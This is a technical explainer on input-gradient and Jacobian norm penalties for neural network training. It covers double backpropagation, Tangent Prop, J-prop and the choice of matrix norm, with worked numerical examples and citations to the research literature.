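# Input-gradient and Jacobian norm penalties in neural network training

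## What a smoothness penalty measures

Input-gradient and Jacobian norm penalties are extra terms in a neural network's training objective that push the network towards outputs that change only slightly when the input changes slightly. Each penalty is the squared norm of a derivative with respect to the input, evaluated at the training examples. Drucker and LeCun introduced the idea in 1991, as Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori recount in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017), and other groups have rediscovered it several times since. Some of these groups wanted better accuracy on new data, while others wanted classifiers that a tiny malicious change to an image could not fool, or gradients that a person could read as an explanation.

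### Classifiers, logits and loss

Most of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one raw score for each of $K$ classes. These scores are the logits, $z = f_\theta(x)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the network. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. To turn logits into probabilities, the classifier applies the softmax function:

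$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}.$$

Logits of (2, 1, 0), for instance, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The usual measure of how wrong the classifier is on an example is the cross-entropy loss, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. With the logits above, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Gradient descent lowers the average loss $L$ in small steps. Each step computes the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which is how fast $L$ changes with each of the weights $\theta$, and then updates the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples rather than the whole training set.

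The cross-entropy loss depends only on the network's probabilities at the training examples. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss even if one has nearly constant logits around every example and the other has logits that change sharply within a very small distance. A smoothness penalty makes the objective sensitive to that difference.

### The input gradient and the Jacobian

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of a single number with respect to each input coordinate, with the weights held fixed. That number is usually the loss, which makes the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$. For an image, the gradient has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

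A classifier has $K$ logits rather than one, so its full set of derivatives fills a matrix. This is the Jacobian, with $J_{ci} = \partial f_c / \partial x_i$: one row per output, one column per input coordinate. Each row is the input gradient of one logit. A small example, with three classes and two input coordinates, is enough to do most of the arithmetic by hand:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

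The Jacobian matters because it predicts the effect of a small input change $\delta$. To first order,

$$f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J\delta,$$

which is where Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, begin their analysis. Raise the first input coordinate by 0.1 in the example and the logits change by (0.2, 0, −0.1). If they started at (2, 1, 0), they are now about (2.2, 1, −0.1).

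For ReLU networks, the first-order formula is exact when the perturbation $\delta$ is small enough. These networks alternate linear maps with units that keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) write the Jacobian of such a network as a product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between each consecutive pair to mark which units are on. The Jacobian therefore stays constant until $\delta$ is large enough to switch a unit on or off, which moves the input into another linear piece with another Jacobian.

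### Average and worst-case sensitivity

A penalty needs one number, so the matrix has to shrink to a size. Two sizes recur in this literature.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In the example the squares add up to 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7, so the squared Frobenius norm is 7 and the norm itself about 2.65. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector:

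$$\|J\|_2 = \max_{\|v\|_2 = 1} \|Jv\|_2.$$

The spectral norm of $J$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $J^\top J$. Here that eigenvalue is $(7 + \sqrt{13})/2 \approx 5.30$, so the norm is about 2.30.

The spectral norm measures how much the logits move per unit of input change in the direction that moves them most. An input change of length 0.1 moves the logits by at most about 0.23, reached when the change points along (0.96, −0.29). A change of the same length at right angles to that direction moves them by only 0.13.

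The Frobenius norm is about the average direction. Suppose the input change is random noise, with an independent Gaussian value of variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, expand the expected squared output change. The cross terms between different coordinates average to zero, and what remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|_2^2 = \sigma^2 \sum_{c,i} J_{ci}^2 = \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2.$$

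With $\sigma = 0.1$, the example gives 0.01 × 7 = 0.07. Novak and colleagues apply the identity to the Jacobian of the probabilities, but the algebra is the same for any output. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) applies it to networks that predict how a scene will develop after an action, to measure how strongly they amplify noise in their observations. In every task, the version trained on noisy inputs had the smaller norm.

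A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. The spectral norm is the largest of them, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. The example has two, 2.30 and 1.30, with squares 5.30 and 1.70. The spectral norm can therefore never exceed the Frobenius norm, and a small Frobenius norm guarantees a small spectral norm. Varga and colleagues use the Frobenius norm as a stand-in for the spectral norm because the two differ by at most a constant factor. That factor can be as large as the square root of the number of classes, or about 32 for a thousand-class problem. They also caution that penalties within a constant factor of each other can still lead training to very different networks.

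### From small derivatives to wide margins

A change in a classifier's logits matters most when it changes the prediction. The margin of an input is the distance from it to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) defines the margin of a training example as the radius of the largest ball around it that stays inside the region of its class. The two definitions agree when the example is correctly classified.

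An upper bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm gives a lower bound on the margin. With the earlier logits of (2, 1, 0), the prediction changes when another logit exceeds the first, and the nearest tie is at (1.5, 1.5, 0), a distance of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If the spectral norm stays at or below 2.30 along the input's path, the input must move at least 0.71 / 2.30 ≈ 0.31 to reach a tie. Sokolić and colleagues prove a bound of this form for deep networks, dividing a score for the correct class's lead by the largest spectral norm in the neighbourhood. The bound is conservative. If the example Jacobian held everywhere, the true margin would be 0.45, because the input direction that changes the logits fastest differs slightly from the one that closes the gap fastest.

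Halving every logit reduces the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from 7 to 1.75, but it also halves the lead of the winning class, so the margin is unchanged. Shrinking the Jacobian therefore does not by itself increase the margin. The ordinary loss has to keep the lead large while the penalty keeps the derivative small, and the balance between them depends on the penalty's weight.

### The general objective

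Nearly all the methods fit one template:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\|D_\theta(x_i)\big\|^2 .$$

Here $D_\theta(x_i)$ is the chosen derivative at training example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary training. A very large $\lambda$ favours a network whose output hardly depends on its input, which makes the network useless. Values of $\lambda$ do not carry over from paper to paper, partly because conventions differ. For example, Hoffman and colleagues put $\lambda/2$ in front of the penalty.

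One choice is which output to differentiate. With the loss, $D$ is a single input gradient and the result is the loss-gradient penalty; *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this form with the cross-entropy loss. With the logits, $D$ is the Jacobian and the result is the Jacobian penalty. Some researchers differentiate the probabilities instead. Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the probabilities predicted test performance better than the Jacobian of the logits did, but Varga and colleagues found that a penalty worked better on the logits. Both findings can be right, because a quantity that predicts performance well may not be a good one to penalize. The softmax is almost flat wherever the classifier is very confident, so the probabilities there barely change even if the logits change quickly, and a penalty on them provides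 little gradient for training.

Penalties also differ in the norm they use. Most work uses the squared Frobenius norm, which penalizes all the Jacobian's singular values. A penalty on the squared spectral norm, such as the one Roth and colleagues compute at each training example, penalizes only the largest. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) argues for penalizing only the largest singular value, though of the network's weight matrices rather than its Jacobian, because shrinking a matrix in every direction may discard information about the input that the classifier needs.

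The template measures smoothness at the training examples, and the result depends on this choice. Novak and colleagues took a network with perfect training accuracy on handwritten digits and measured its Jacobian norm along closed loops through the space of images. The norm was much lower near the training images than far from them, so an average over the training set describes the network where it is already smoothest.

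To describe a whole region one needs the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs in that region:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

For a differentiable function on a convex region, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian in that region. If the Jacobian were the same as in the example everywhere, the constant would be 2.30. For a real network, the training examples are a sample of the region, so the largest Jacobian norm at those examples is only a lower bound on the constant, as Khromov and Singh point out in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023).

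A penalty applied at the training examples lowers the derivative there, but the network can still be steep elsewhere. A bound on the Lipschitz constant limits how steep the network can be anywhere in the region, even far from the data. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) allows for both in one objective, with one term for the average size of the gradient and another for its maximum.

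### Derivatives with respect to inputs and to weights

All the derivatives above are with respect to the input. Training also takes derivatives with respect to the weights, and several penalties on those derivatives have almost the same names, so the two kinds of penalty are easy to confuse.

The smallest possible network has one weight $w$, one input $x$, and output $wx$. The derivative of the output is $w$ with respect to the input and $x$ with respect to the weight. Penalizing the square of the input derivative keeps the weight small, while penalizing the square of the weight derivative would have no effect, since training cannot change the data. More generally, the Jacobian of a purely linear classifier with respect to its input is its weight matrix. Penalizing the squared Frobenius norm of this Jacobian is therefore the same as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights,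 but the two penalties differ in networks with nonlinear layers.

Both derivatives appear in a single training step, which is one source of the confusion. The algorithm in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) computes the input gradient of the loss for each example in the batch, estimates the average of its squared norm, and adds $\lambda$ times that estimate to the loss. It then differentiates the total with respect to the weights to update them, so the weight derivative is used to control the input derivative.

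Some methods with similar names concern the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, not the input. Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, penalize its norm, $\|\nabla_\theta L\|$, to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. They warn that this is not the same as making a network stable to changes in its input. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, show that the finite steps of gradient descent act like a penalty on large weight gradients, even with no extra term in the objective. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still uses "gradient regularization" to mean the squared norm of the weight gradient.

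"Jacobian penalty" is no safer. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, study a term of that name with the formula

$$\frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\partial_W f(x_i)\|_2^2,$$

where $W$ is the matrix of first-layer weights. Replace $W$ by $x$ and this would be a penalty on the input gradient. In the same part of the paper they discuss training with noisy inputs and relate it to $\|\nabla_x f\|^2$, so the two kinds of derivative sit a few paragraphs apart. The subscript on the derivative is a better guide than the name of the method.

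A smoothness penalty can also use derivatives with respect to values inside the network. *DREG* (2026) penalizes derivatives layer by layer, on the argument that individual layers can distort what passes through them even when the network's overall input gradient is well behaved. For example, if one layer multiplies its input by ten and the next divides by ten, their combined derivative is one, so no penalty on the input gradient could detect the scaling.

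## Penalizing the input gradient of the loss

Drucker and Le Cun (1991) introduced the first of these penalties in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, with a training method they called double backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation applies the chain rule backwards from the loss, layer by layer, to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight. Double backpropagation continues back to the input, then differentiates the result with respect to the weights.

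Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks to perform well on examples outside the training set. A character with a few slightly darker pixels is still the same character, so a small change to the image should barely change the outputs. They therefore added a term to the usual error that penalizes sensitivity to such changes. In the form that later researchers took up, this term is the loss-gradient penalty, $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2^2$.

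Drucker and Le Cun had no software for the second differentiation, so they derived the formulas by hand. According to Etmann's *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), their 1992 derivation covers only networks with one hidden layer. Slow hardware was also an obstacle, and Varga and colleagues report that the experiments used networks with at most two hidden layers.

### Tangent Prop: choosing the directions

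The loss-gradient penalty treats all directions of input change alike, but a designer often knows that some changes are harmless. Rotating a handwritten 3 by a few degrees leaves it a 3, while adding strokes on the left turns it into an 8, and a good classifier should respond to the second change. *Tangent Prop*, from the same period, by Simard, Victorri, Le Cun and colleagues, penalizes the derivative only along directions the designer has specified as harmless.

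Each direction comes from a transformation $s(\alpha, x)$, such as rotation of the image $x$ by an angle $\alpha$, with $s(0, x) = x$. The tangent vector is the rate at which the image changes as the transformation begins:

$$t = \frac{\partial s(\alpha, x)}{\partial \alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha = 0}.$$

To estimate $t$ in practice, one rotates the image by a tiny angle, smooths it so that the pixels change continuously, subtracts the original and divides by the angle. The product $Jt$ is then the rate at which the outputs change under rotation, and the penalty is $\|Jt\|^2$. If the outputs should change at a known non-zero rate, the penalty measures the distance between $Jt$ and that rate instead.

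The example Jacobian from before has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Along the first input coordinate, $Jt$ is (2, 0, −1), with a squared norm of 5. Along the second, it is (0, 1, 1), with a squared norm of 2. A designer who knows that only the second direction is harmless would penalize the 2 but not the 5. Penalizing both directions gives 7, the full squared Frobenius norm.

A few tangent vectors cover many transformations, because the derivative along a sum of directions is the sum of the derivatives along each. For example, a network whose outputs have zero derivative under horizontal and vertical shifts also has zero derivative under any small diagonal shift. Simard and colleagues note that six basic transformations are enough to generate every linear change of coordinates in a two-dimensional image.

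An alternative to Tangent Prop is to add distorted copies of the training examples. Simard and colleagues object that the network learns very little from each copy because it is so similar to the original. They compared the two approaches on a toy problem, a function of one variable with three flat stretches. Training on nine points took about 8,000 passes through the data to reach a stable result. Tangent Prop, with three points and a target slope of zero at each, took about 1,300. Each pass also took less computation, so the overall speedup was about tenfold. The problem favoured Tangent Prop because the target function was flat around the training points. If the designer specifies the wrong invariance, the network will learn to ignore information it needs.

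### Later rediscoveries

Tangent Prop and double backpropagation both predate the software that made them easy to use. Once that software was available, several groups reinvented the loss-gradient penalty or something close to it. Varga and colleagues say they were one of these groups. They started from a gradient penalty that Gulrajani and colleagues had used to train generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce data and another learns to tell it from real data. They found the older papers, which rarely cited one another, only afterwards.

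Ororbia and colleagues had meanwhile arrived at the Drucker–Le Cun formula, which they named DataGrad and intended as a defense against malicious inputs. They approximated the derivative of the gradient by altering each training example to change its loss, then penalizing the difference between the two losses. Ross and Doshi-Velez computed the derivative exactly in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Czarnecki and colleagues developed a related method, Sobolev training, in which a network learns to match the derivatives of the target function. It applies when those derivatives are known, for example when one network is learning to imitate another.

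With automatic differentiation, the loss-gradient penalty takes a line or two of code. Etmann objects that this convenience hides how the calculation depends on the architecture, and that dependence matters.

### Double backpropagation by hand

A network with one hidden unit is small enough to work through step by step. Let $f(x) = v\tanh(wx)$, with weights $w = 1$ and $v = 2$, input $x = 0.5$, target 0 and loss $\ell = f^2/2$. The slope of tanh at $a$ is $1 - \tanh^2 a$. Subscripts in the table mark partial derivatives, so $\ell_h$ means $\partial \ell / \partial h$.

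| Stage | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $a = wx$ | 0.500 |
| | $h = \tanh a$ | 0.462 |
| | $f = vh$ | 0.924 |
| | $\ell = f^2/2$ | 0.427 |
| Backward pass to the input | $\ell_f = f$ | 0.924 |
| | $\ell_h = v\,\ell_f$ | 1.848 |
| | $\ell_a = (1 - h^2)\,\ell_h$ | 1.454 |
| | $\ell_x = w\,\ell_a$ | 1.454 |
| Squared norm | $R = \ell_x^2$ | 2.113 |

The input gradient is about 1.45, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.0145. Ordinary training doesn't compute the last line of the backward pass, because it needs derivatives with respect to the weights, not the input.

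We still need to find how the penalty $R$ changes with $w$ and $v$. This is complicated because each weight appears twice in the table. The weight $w$ multiplies $x$ in the forward pass and $\ell_a$ in the backward pass, while $v$ multiplies $h$ and then $\ell_f$. Etmann handles this by treating the two passes, placed end to end, as one network of twice the depth and backpropagating through all of it, an idea he traces to Drucker and Le Cun.

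The calculation starts at the bottom of the table. The derivative of $R$ with respect to $\ell_x$ is $2 \times 1.454 = 2.907$. Since $\ell_x = w\,\ell_a$, the backward use of $w$ contributes $2.907 \times 1.454 = 4.227$ to $R_w$. One line up, the derivative with respect to $\ell_h$ is $2.907 \times 0.786 = 2.287$, where 0.786 is the slope of tanh. The backward use of $v$ therefore contributes $2.287 \times 0.924 = 2.113$ to $R_v$. The derivative with respect to $\ell_f$ is $2.287 \times 2 = 4.573$, which completes what Etmann calls the backward-backward pass.

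Because $\ell_f = f$, the 4.573 carries over to the forward half of the table, and the forward-backward pass begins. The forward use of $v$ contributes $4.573 \times 0.462 = 2.113$, which brings $R_v$ to 4.227. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $4.573 \times 2 = 9.146$.

The next step has no counterpart in ordinary backpropagation. The value $a$ affects $R$ by two routes. It determines $h$, which contributes $9.146 \times 0.786 = 7.193$. But it also determines the slope $1 - h^2$, which the backward pass used as a multiplier. The rate at which the slope changes with $a$ is the second derivative of tanh, $-2h(1-h^2) = -0.727$. Multiplied by the effect of the slope on $R$, which is $2.907 \times 1.848 = 5.374$, it contributes −3.906. The sum of the two routes is 3.287, and multiplying by $x = 0.5$ gives 1.643, the contribution from the forward use of $w$. In total,

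$$R_w = 4.227 + 1.643 = 5.870, \qquad R_v = 4.227 .$$

Leaving out the second derivative would give $R_w = 7.82$. A direct check confirms that the term is needed, since increasing $w$ from 1 to 1.01 raises the penalty from 2.113 to 2.172, a rise of 0.059, or 5.9 per unit of $w$.

Training adds $\lambda$ times these numbers to the ordinary derivatives of the loss, which are 0.727 for $w$ and 0.427 for $v$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a step size of 0.1, one update moves the weights to about 0.87 and 1.92, and the input gradient falls from 1.45 to 1.08. Without the penalty, an update with the same step size would lower it to 1.25.

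Weight decay would also shrink both weights here, but large weights and large derivatives do not always go together, as Flake and Pearlmutter point out in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*. With $w = 10$ in the example, tanh is nearly flat at $x = 0.5$, so the input gradient drops to about 0.007, some two hundred times smaller than at $w = 1$. The weight decay penalty is far larger for this network than for the original, while the loss-gradient penalty is far smaller, even though the output now rises very steeply near $x = 0$. Neither result is quite what one would want. Training has to rely on the ordinary loss to rule out the second network, which works here because that loss rises from 0.43 to 2.0.

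### The general calculation

Writing in 1999, Flake and Pearlmutter wanted one algorithm for a whole class of derivative penalties. Their method, J-prop, finds the weight derivatives of either of two quantities:

$$\tfrac12\|J^\top u - c\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12\|Jt - b\|^2 .$$

Here $u$ is a direction in output space, $t$ is a direction in input space, and $c$ and $b$ are the desired derivatives. The first expression gives the loss-gradient penalty when $c$ is zero and $u$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs. The second is Tangent Prop, with $t$ as the tangent vector.

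J-prop rests on a neat identity. Write $g$ for the input gradient of the loss. For the loss-gradient penalty the identity is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac12\|g\|^2 = \frac{d}{dr}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x + r g)\,\bigg|_{r=0},$$

with $g$ held fixed on the right. In words, the weight gradient of the penalty is the rate at which the ordinary weight gradient changes as the input moves in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The tanh example bears this out. Moving $x$ by $0.01 \times 1.454$, to 0.5145, raises the derivative of the loss with respect to $v$ from 0.427 to 0.448, a rate of about 2.1. Doubling it, since $R$ is $g^2$ rather than half of it, recovers the 4.2 found above. No one has to build the full matrix of mixed second derivatives, and the cost is a constant multiple of an ordinary gradient.

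Flake and Pearlmutter derive J-prop with $u$ held constant, but in double backpropagation $u$ depends on the network's error, which changes with the weights. The calculation has to include that dependence. Treating the error as a constant in the tanh example would give an $R_v$ of 2.11, half the correct value.

For a layer with any number of units and activation function $\phi$, so that $h = \phi(a)$, the two routes through $a$ become

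$$R_a = \phi'(a)\odot R_h \;+\; \phi''(a)\odot \ell_h \odot R_{\ell_a},$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry and $R_{\ell_a}$ is the derivative of $R$ with respect to $\ell_a$. The second term is where the curvature of the activation enters. Etmann derives an equation of this form that holds for convolutional layers as well as fully connected ones.

With ReLU units the curvature term vanishes, because a ReLU is made of two straight pieces and its second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it does not exist. The penalty can still train the weights, because the slope of the network is a product of weights and changes when they do.

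In a ReLU network, a small change in a bias (the constant added to a unit's input) normally leaves every unit on the same linear piece, so the Jacobian of the logits does not change. Varga and colleagues conclude that gradient penalties give the biases no training signal. Etmann confirms this for penalties on the derivatives of the logits, but not for the loss-gradient penalty. Changing a bias still shifts the logits, which changes the error, and the input gradient of the loss depends on the error.

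The kinks cause a different problem. A unit with output $v\max(0, wx + b)$ has slope $vw$ when it is on and 0 when it is off, so the penalty can jump when a unit switches during training, even though the ordinary loss is continuous. Etmann plotted these jumps in a small ReLU network trained to reproduce a sine curve. They were obvious for a single training example, but averaging over a batch of 256 examples made the curve nearly smooth. This is a toy demonstration, but it agrees with the results of Varga and colleagues, who saw no training difficulties on real tasks that they could attribute to the discontinuities.

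### The error inside the input gradient

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the input gradient has a simple form that explains much of how the penalty behaves. Let $y$ now be the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Substituting the softmax into the loss, and using the fact that the entries of $y$ sum to 1, gives

$$\ell = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c = -\sum_c y_c z_c + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

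Differentiate with respect to one logit. The first term gives $-y_c$. The second gives $e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the softmax probability $p_c$ again. So $\partial \ell/\partial z_c = p_c - y_c$. The logits depend on the input through the Jacobian, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - y).$$

Varga and colleagues prove this identity to show that the loss-gradient penalty indirectly penalizes the Jacobian. It measures one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows rather than the whole matrix, with the classifier's errors on that example as the weights.

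Using errors as weights has the benefit that any slope shared by all the logits cancels out, because the entries of $p - y$ sum to zero. Adding 5 to every entry in the first column of the example matrix would raise its squared Frobenius norm from 7 to 92, but it would not change the loss-gradient penalty. Raising all the logits by the same amount also leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Why the penalty fades

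The cost of this weighting appears as training succeeds. Keep the example matrix fixed and let class 1 be correct:

$$J^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose early in training the probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Then $p - y$ is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the input gradient is (−0.7, 0.3), and its squared norm is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Later the probabilities reach (0.97, 0.02, 0.01). The errors are a tenth as large, so the input gradient is (−0.07, 0.03) and its squared norm is 0.0058. The penalty has fallen by a factor of 100, while the Jacobian has stayed the same.

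The loss shrinks too, but more slowly, from 0.357 to 0.030. When the classifier is nearly certain of the right answer, the loss is roughly proportional to the remaining error, while the penalty is proportional to its square. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalty falls from 1.6 times the loss to a fifth of it. If the network can fit the training set almost perfectly, the penalty nearly disappears late in training.

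The penalty therefore acts mostly on the examples that the network gets wrong. With probabilities of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and the same Jacobian, the squared norm is 4.81. One such example among 99 well-fitted ones would account for about 89 per cent of the total penalty. If the mistake comes from a wrong label, the penalty smooths the network mainly around a point that should not have influenced it.

The network can also reduce the penalty by becoming steeper. With logits of (2, 1, 0), the squared norm of the input gradient is 0.69. Multiplying the whole logit function by four raises the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian sixteenfold, from 7 to 112. But the logits become (8, 4, 0) and the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 98 per cent, so the errors shrink much faster than the slopes grow, and the penalty falls to 0.027. The margin does not change, just as it did not when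 the logits were halved earlier. A falling loss-gradient penalty on a correctly classified example may therefore reflect only rising confidence.

This makes $\lambda$ hard to set. Simard and colleagues called the corresponding coefficient in Tangent Prop "tremendously important", because it determines the trade-off between fitting the data and controlling the derivative. With the loss-gradient penalty, the trade-off also changes as the errors shrink. In the example, $\lambda$ would have to be about eight and a half times larger at the later stage to restore the early balance between penalty and loss. If training used that larger value from the start, the penalty would begin at nearly fourteen times the loss, which may keep the network from fitting the data at all. The best value depends on how long training runs and how closely the network can fit its data, so a value that works on one dataset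 may be far too weak or too strong on another.

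## Penalizing the Jacobian of the outputs

The Jacobian penalty leaves the classifier's errors out of the calculation. Where the loss-gradient penalty measures one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, $J^\top(p-y)$, this one measures the whole matrix:

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|J(x_i)\|_F^2 .$$

The formula contains neither the label nor the probabilities, so the penalty depends only on how steeply the logits change with the input. For the example matrix, it stays at 7 as the predicted probability of the correct class rises, while the loss-gradient penalty shrinks. The Jacobian penalty can also be applied to unlabelled inputs.

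Scaling up all the logits on a correctly classified example lowers the cross-entropy loss and can also shrink the loss-gradient penalty. But it raises the Jacobian penalty, which therefore discourages such scaling.

The weight of a Jacobian penalty is easier to set than that of a loss-gradient penalty. Varga and colleagues searched a grid of weights for several penalties and found that only the loss-gradient penalty needed careful tuning, probably because it fades as the fit improves. They used 2,000 training examples from each of two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The best weight for the loss-gradient penalty was 50 on MNIST and 1 on CIFAR-10. For a Jacobian penalty estimated from random projections, the best weights were 0.03 and 0.003. Neither weight carried over between datasets, but the Jacobian penalty's weight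 changed by a factor of 10 rather than 50.

Penalizing the whole matrix also counts any slope that all the logits share, which the loss-gradient penalty ignores. Removing this shared slope from the example would lower the squared Frobenius norm from 7 to 5.33. The flaw is mild because training can remove the shared slope without raising the loss. The penalty also counts the slopes of classes that the network has no chance of predicting. Varga and colleagues tried penalizing only the row of the correct class, which makes the penalty depend on the label again, and got slightly lower accuracy. The more serious drawback is the amount of computation, since the full matrix requires one input gradient per class.

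### Logits or probabilities

A designer can take the Jacobian before or after the softmax. The chain rule connects the two:

$$J_{\text{prob}} = \big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)\,J .$$

Each row of the new matrix is one class's probability times the difference between that class's logit slope and the probability-weighted average slope. At logits of (2, 1, 0), the example's squared Frobenius norm drops from 7 to 0.47. If the probabilities move to (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) while $J$ stays the same, the softmax is nearly flat, or saturated, and the squared norm drops to 0.0083, more than fifty times smaller.

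A penalty on the probabilities therefore fades in much the same way as the loss-gradient penalty, except that it fades whenever the network is confident, even if the network is wrong. Suppose the first class is correct but the network gives it a probability of 0.01 and gives 0.97 to the second. The loss-gradient penalty is then about 5, because the error is large, while the penalty on the probabilities is about 0.001.

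Sokolić and colleagues penalize the Jacobian of the probabilities. They prove that multiplying a vector by the softmax's Jacobian never lengthens it, so a small Jacobian for the logits guarantees a small one for the probabilities. The converse does not hold, as the saturated example shows.

The experimental evidence for preferring logits is thin, and saturation is a stronger argument for them. On 2,000 MNIST examples, Varga and colleagues reached 97.76 per cent accuracy with the full penalty on the logits and 97.63 per cent with the full penalty on the probabilities. Over ten runs the standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. The random-projection version on the logits did score significantly higher than the penalty on the probabilities, at 97.79 per cent.

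### Frobenius, spectral and nuclear norms

Besides the Frobenius and spectral norms, a penalty can use the nuclear norm, which is the plain sum of the singular values. For the example matrix, with singular values of 2.30 and 1.30, it is 3.61. To see what each penalty favours, reduce one singular value at a time by 0.1 and compare how much the penalty falls:

| Penalty | Value for the example | Fall when 2.30 becomes 2.20 | Fall when 1.30 becomes 1.20 |
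|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Frobenius norm | 7.00 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Squared spectral norm | 5.30 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.61 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The squared Frobenius norm shrinks every singular value, but with less force as the value gets smaller. Removing a singular value of 0.1 would reduce the penalty by only 0.01. The nuclear norm applies the same force at every size, so it can push small singular values to zero. The resulting Jacobian has low rank, so the output responds to only a few directions of input change. The spectral norm penalizes only the largest singular value, so it limits the response in the most sensitive direction and leaves the other directions unpenalized.

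The margin bound of Sokolić and colleagues depends on the spectral norm, so that is the norm they would have liked to penalize. Differentiating it requires a singular value decomposition of the Jacobian at every training example, which they considered too slow. They used the Frobenius norm as a surrogate, on the strength of the inequality

$$\frac{\|J\|_F^2}{\mathrm{rank}(J)} \;\le\; \|J\|_2^2 \;\le\; \|J\|_F^2 .$$

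In the example this reads 3.5 ≤ 5.30 ≤ 7.

Power iteration approximates the spectral norm without a decomposition. It takes any vector $v$, replaces it with $J^\top J v$ rescaled to length one, and repeats, which turns $v$ towards the direction that $J$ stretches most. In the example, one round starting from (1, 0) gives (0.98, −0.20), which the matrix stretches by a factor of 2.296, close to the exact 2.303. The estimate is always a lower bound, because $J$ cannot stretch any vector by more than the spectral norm. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann used a method of this kind to make approximating the spectral norm practical, which Varga and colleagues had thought infeasible.

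The nuclear norm looks even less practical, because it needs all the singular values. Scarvelis and Solomon (2024), in *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning*, consider a network that removes noise from colour images of 1024 by 1024 pixels. Its Jacobian at a single image would fill nearly 40 terabytes. They avoid the decomposition by splitting the network into two blocks, $f = g \circ h$, and penalizing

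$$\tfrac12\Big(\|J_g\|_F^2 + \|J_h\|_F^2\Big).$$

The case of one singular value $\sigma$ shows why this works. If the first block stretches by $a$ and the second by $b$, with $ab = \sigma$, then $\tfrac12(a^2+b^2)$ is smallest when $a = b = \sqrt{\sigma}$, where it equals $\sigma$. Splitting both singular values of the example evenly in this way gives 2.30 + 1.30 = 3.61, the nuclear norm. An uneven split gives a larger value. For example, if $h$ passes its two inputs through unchanged and $g$ computes the whole function, the expression is (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5.

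Scarvelis and Solomon prove that the two training problems have the same optimal value when $g$ and $h$ can be any smooth functions. For a particular network partway through training, their expression is only an upper bound on the nuclear norm. They also replace the two Frobenius norms with noise-based estimates, which avoids computing any Jacobians.

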